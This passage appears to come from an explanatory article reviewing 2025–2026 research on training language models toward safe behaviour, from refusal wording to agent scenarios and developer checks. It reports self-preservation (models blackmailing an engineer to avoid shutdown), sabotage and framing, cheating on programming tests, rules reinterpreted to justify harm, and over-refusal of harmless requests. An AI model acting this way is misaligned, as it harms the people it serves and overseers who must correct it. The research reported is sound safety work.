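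The harmful requests and the look-alikes came from different collections, but the model probably learned something more general than how to tell the two sources apart. It also improved on four collections of look-alikes that weren't part of its training, and it stayed nearly as safe on five other sets of harmful requests. Quality fell, however. A judge model preferred the new Qwen model's answers in only 45.8 percent of comparisons with the model that had refusal training alone, and Llama's score on a test of elementary science fell from 45 to 39 percent.

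### The refusal sentence and the reason

Grouping requests correctly still leaves out the reason. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, added it by separating two parts of a typical refusal. One is a stock sentence such as "I'm unable to assist with that request", and the other is a rationale, which explains what is wrong with the request. They fine-tuned base models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests, changing only the form of the responses to the harmful ones. The table shows the percentage of harmless look-alikes from XSTest that the models answered, and the percentage of harmful requests that they answered in each of two other collections:

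| Responses to harmful requests in training | Look-alikes, Llama-3.1-8B | Look-alikes, Mistral-7B | Harmful, Llama-3.1-8B | Harmful, Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, then rationale | 39 | 49 | 2 and 2 | 1 and 0 |
| Refusal only | 48 | 56 | 3 and 2 | 5 and 1 |
| Rationale, then refusal | 60 | 60 | 2 and 4 | 3 and 2 |
| Rationale only | 71 | 75 | 2 and 6 | 4 and 6 |
| Rationale only, in general terms | 66 | 69 | 3 and 2 | 4 and 3 |
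| Rationale only, naming the requested act | 80 | 83 | 4 and 5 | 6 and 8 |

Both models did worse on the look-alikes after training on refusals followed by rationales than after training on the refusal sentence alone. This may be because the model learns to write the rationale only after it has already refused. A model trained on rationales alone has to begin its response by naming a danger in the request. The question "How do I blow up a balloon?" contains no danger, and the model trained on rationales alone gave the steps. The model trained on refusals followed by rationales declined and warned about handling balloons safely.

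Rationales that named what the user wanted to do, such as "counterfeiting money is illegal," worked better than general ones such as "this kind of behavior is illegal," which could follow almost any harmful request. The slightly higher rates of harmful answers are a real but small drawback. On four collections that include disguised harmful requests, Llama answered 20 percent of requests after training on rationales alone and 21 percent after training on refusals with rationales.

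The refusal sentence may cause some of the harm because it is the same every time. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" before every rationale, Llama answered only 44 percent of the look-alikes. With fifteen different refusal sentences instead of one, it answered 55 percent. A model can easily learn to predict a fixed opening from anything the harmful requests have in common, including risky-sounding words.

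They also removed parts of the look-alikes and measured how much this changed the entropy of the model's first token. After training on rationales alone, the most influential parts were relevant to the meaning in 78 of 79 cases. After training on refusals with rationales, they were relevant in 7 cases, while isolated risky words dominated in 48.

In another experiment, the researchers added the refusal sentence only to requests that contained a chosen word. When the word was "shoot", the model went from answering 88 percent of harmless requests containing it to 72 percent. For "kill", the share fell from 82 to 76 percent, a difference of only three requests, since there were 50 test requests for each word. Requests about money were an exception, showing that the association isn't always limited to the chosen word. The model answered 60 percent of them after training on rationales alone, but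 only 42 percent when the refusal sentence was linked to any of the other four words.

These experiments compare a bare refusal with an explanation on the same harmful requests. Few of the mathematics studies made such a direct comparison. But every version of the model learned by imitating a response rather than from a penalty on the harmful answer.

Guard models, which are classifiers that check other models' answers for harm, can learn the reverse of this shortcut. In two widely used training sets, almost every refusal of a harmful request is labelled "harmless". *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) found that refusal wording could therefore make a guard accept a harmful answer. Guards trained on a wider variety of safe answers were much less vulnerable.

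### Training away an unsafe action

A chat model can refuse a harmful request in its first few words, but an agent (a model that carries out tasks with tools) may come across an opportunity to do harm that nobody asked for. In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several developers sometimes took such opportunities in fictional scenarios, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe in *Teaching Claude Why* how Anthropic tried to remove this behaviour from Claude Sonnet 4. They measured how often the model acted unsafely in scenarios that tempted it to commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime.

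The researchers first tried the most direct method, supervised fine-tuning on examples of the right behaviour. Claude generated tens of thousands of scenarios similar to the test, and the researchers kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model had not taken the unsafe action. Training on these lowered the rate of unsafe actions only from 22 to 15 percent.

The researchers then added instructions about ethics to the model's prompt while it responded to the scenarios, and removed them before training on the responses. In the new transcripts, the model more often discussed why an action would be wrong, whereas in the earlier ones it had often just ignored the opportunity. Training on the best of these datasets lowered the rate to about 3 percent.

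A third dataset contained no scenarios of this kind. In it, a user faces an ethical dilemma, such as whether to break a rule to reach a reasonable goal, and the model gives advice. The table compares the datasets:

| Training data | Size in tokens | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Declining the unsafe action | 30 million | 15% |
| Declining, with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | 3% |
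| Declining, with ethical reasoning | about 85 million | 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million | 1% |
| The same, without revising the users' questions | | 2% |
| The same, without revising the model's answers | | 19% |

Training on the advice was as effective as training on a dataset 28 times larger, and it generalised better. The model trained on advice also did best overall in a broader automated audit of behaviour, ahead of the models trained on either set of scenarios.

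One reason may be that a transcript in which the model just continues its work is consistent with many rules. The model could learn that blackmail is wrong, or that it should ignore personal information in emails in stories like this one. Advice on many different dilemmas is consistent with fewer such rules. But the results don't show that the reasons alone made the difference. Claude revised its answers by rereading each conversation alongside the relevant part of its constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes the character and values it wants Claude to have. This could have improved the advice as well as the reasoning behind it. The extra instructions in the second dataset could also have changed what the model did beyond declining. The number of examples is a less likely explanation, because the results were similar when the researchers repeated some comparisons with 8,000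 transcripts in each dataset.

The model's explanations show that it could recognise the problem before it was trained on advice, and that the training changed how much weight the problem had in its decision. In one case before the training, it wrote that using an engineer's affair as leverage could count as blackmail, but put its assigned goal first. After the training, it considered the same option and rejected it because a goal "doesn't justify any means to achieve it".

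Training a model on scenarios like those in the test also makes the test less useful. Kutasov and colleagues found that this training lowered the rate of misbehaviour in the test but not in their other audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such scenarios, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such scenarios.

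These experiments mostly use supervised fine-tuning, so they compare demonstrations with reasons and don't test penalties directly. Kutasov and colleagues report that reinforcement learning on the same prompts had similar effects, but they don't give separate results for penalising the unsafe actions. We therefore can't tell whether penalising 10,000 acts of blackmail would have achieved more or less than training on 10,000 transcripts of declining it.

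### Teaching the reasons before the examples

Another approach is to teach the model the reasons before training it on examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of Llama-3.1-8B on different sets of documents about the assistant's values. They then fine-tuned both copies on identical conversations in which the assistant preferred some cheeses to others, for example cream cheese to Brie. One set of documents attributed these preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other to a liking for American culture. After fine-tuning, the first copy also preferred cheaper items in areas such as art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

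The conversations themselves fit both explanations equally well. A list of rejected answers similarly doesn't show why they were rejected, and the experiment shows that earlier training can determine which explanation a model adopts.

Li and colleagues then used the method to reduce unsafe actions by agents. They wrote a model specification, a document describing how a model should behave, and explained in it why fear of being replaced can distort judgment and why good ends may not justify harmful means. They trained the models on documents about this specification, then on ordinary conversations that followed it. The two stages together lowered the rate of unsafe actions from 68 to 5 percent for Qwen2.5-32B and from 54 to 7 percent for Qwen3-32B. Neither stage alone lowered the rates nearly as much. Fine-tuning on conversations with written-out reasoning, but without the documents, left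 the rates at 48 and 14 percent, respectively. With much more data, however, this simpler method caught up with the two-stage training on Qwen3-32B.

Another experiment compared three specifications based on the same five rules: the rules alone, the rules with reasons, and the rules divided into more detailed ones. Models trained on the rules alone sometimes reinterpreted them to justify a harmful action. More detailed rules made this less common, and adding reasons helped more. For Qwen2.5-32B, it happened in 20 percent of cases with the rules alone, 12 percent with the detailed rules and 2 percent with the rules and reasons.

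Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, found much less benefit from giving reasons. They trained gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on three constitutions with the same rules. One gave no reasons, one told the model to follow the rules because the constitution assigned them, and one derived them from American interests. They then used reinforcement learning to reward breaking the rules. Every version learned to break them, with only small differences between versions. In 92 percent of the models' harmful answers, the reasoning included an argument that the rules didn't apply, for instance because a weapon was small. The figure was 34 percent for the model without a constitution.

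The two results conflict less than they seem to. In the constitution based on American interests, the reason given for avoiding harm was that America's lead in AI depends on the world's trust. That is a motive for following the rule, but it has little to do with what makes an act harmful, so it couldn't help the model decide unclear cases. Khursheed and colleagues also ran a harder test, of whether a model keeps following the rules when training rewards breaking them. Kutasov and colleagues say explicitly that they don't claim their methods would prevent a model from learning to cheat in such conditions. With one training run per constitution, the comparison could also have missed a moderate difference.

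Documents about good behaviour don't always carry over to realistic situations either. Kutasov and colleagues lowered one model's blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent with documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AI systems. But in OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, researchers trained a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models, on 230,000 documents in which fictional AI systems chose the right action and explained why. It did better on multiple-choice questions about similar situations, but on realistic tests of chat and agents it did about as well as a model trained on documents about AI systems that chose badly. OpenAI gave neither model any safety training afterwards. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, the documents also had little effect until the model had learned from conversations how to act on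 them.

### What penalties are good for

Models can also learn broad lessons from scores alone. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) replaced 5 percent of an OpenAI model's reinforcement learning data with difficult conversations from twelve areas, including law, health and engineering. Each conversation had criteria describing a good answer and the failures to avoid, and the model was trained on scores based on these criteria. It did better than a model with the same amount of ordinary training on 44 of 53 independent tests of safety and helpfulness, and significantly worse on three. Its average score across all 53 tests was 9.1 points higher.

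In a stricter experiment, the added conversations were all about health, yet the model still improved on 17 of 19 tests in other areas. On programming tasks that were impossible to solve honestly, it avoided cheating 40 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent for the model with ordinary training. Learning to avoid certain words or topics in medical conversations can't explain these improvements. The scores also rewarded good answers, so penalising bad ones may account for only part of the effect. But the result shows that a model doesn't always need to read an explanation of why an answer is wrong. If the people who design the scores know what they are looking for, and the conversations vary in everything else, the model can apparently learn much of it by comparing them.

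Penalties also take little work, because a grader has to recognise a bad answer but nobody has to write a good one or explain the difference. They are reliable when an automatic check can easily detect the failure, such as when a program fails a test or an agent deletes a protected file or publishes a password.

This method works best on narrow faults. Kutasov and colleagues consider it sensible to train directly against a problem such as one specific jailbreak, which is a prompt designed to get around safety training. If a developer wants an agent never to use a certain command, the agent only has to avoid it, and understanding why would add little. But a model that has learned only to avoid blackmail may still leak documents or sabotage a project for the same purpose.

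Even for a narrow fault, the training method needs care. DPO on pairs made up mostly of refusals cut Llama's refusal rate by more than half. Penalties can also leave an ability in place, as DPO did with the ability to produce toxic text, so they are better suited to changing habits than to removing dangerous knowledge. The loss also has to make the unsafe text less likely, because a model trained to imitate documents that warn against a behaviour can pick up that behaviour.

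A good result after such training may also be misleading. Adversarial training, which corrects failures that testers deliberately provoked, can leave a hidden behaviour in place. Penalising the bad reasoning a model writes down can make that reasoning less visible, according to earlier work that Khursheed and colleagues cite.

### Checks a developer could run

Suppose a developer has trained a model to refuse requests for help with stealing documents. The developer can adapt the five tests for Alice's apples to check this model if they have kept a copy from before the training to compare it with.

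The same harm should also become rarer when the request is worded differently. The developer can translate a request for help with stealing documents, rewrite it in dull office prose or spread it over several messages. For an agent, the developer can give it a different opportunity to act on the same motive. If training dealt with blackmail to avoid replacement, the check could let the agent avoid replacement by deleting an email instead.

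The model should still give useful answers to harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The most informative harmless requests are each matched to a specific harmful one. An example is a question from somebody who has lost the key to their own filing cabinet. The developer should count the pairs in which the model handles both requests correctly. A model that refuses everything has a perfect score on the harmful requests but gets no pair right. If a model refuses 94 percent of the harmful requests and answers 71 percent of the harmless ones, it gets between 65 and 71 percent of the pairs right, depending on how the errors overlap.

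A falling rate of harmful answers could mean more refusals, more safe alternatives, or more vague replies that still contain some of the harmful information, so the developer should count these separately. Problems can also show up in the model's probabilities before they show up in its answers. In experiments by Lu and colleagues, the probability of refusing ordinary requests rose while the model was still answering them.

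To find out whether the model recognises the fault, the developer can show it a transcript of another agent's work and ask which action was wrong and why. The developer should also ask the copy from before the training the same question. Even if the model explains the fault well, the developer still needs the checks on behaviour, because one model recognised blackmail and still chose it.

A model's stated beliefs can be just as misleading about how it will behave after later training. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on about 56,000 documents that presented cheating on flawed programming tests as acceptable. They hoped that a model with this belief could learn to cheat without misbehaving in other ways. The model endorsed the belief and defended it in debates. But when reinforcement learning then taught it to cheat, its scores for general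 misbehaviour ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had not been trained on the documents. Developers who plan further training should therefore repeat the checks on behaviour afterwards.

The last check is to test the model in settings that differ from its training. If the harmful requests in training were blunt and the harmless ones polite, the test should use polite harmful requests and blunt harmless ones. If all the training took place in chat, the test should include agents with tools. The developer should also keep some types of scenario out of the training data entirely and use them as tests.

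To learn whether explanations add anything to penalties, the developer can train some copies of the model with penalties alone, others with penalties and explanations, and a control copy with penalties assigned at random. The developer should then run the same checks on every copy, with enough scenarios to detect rare failures. If a model passes 100 independent scenarios, its true failure rate could still be almost 3 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. Lowering that limit to 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 scenarios without a failure.
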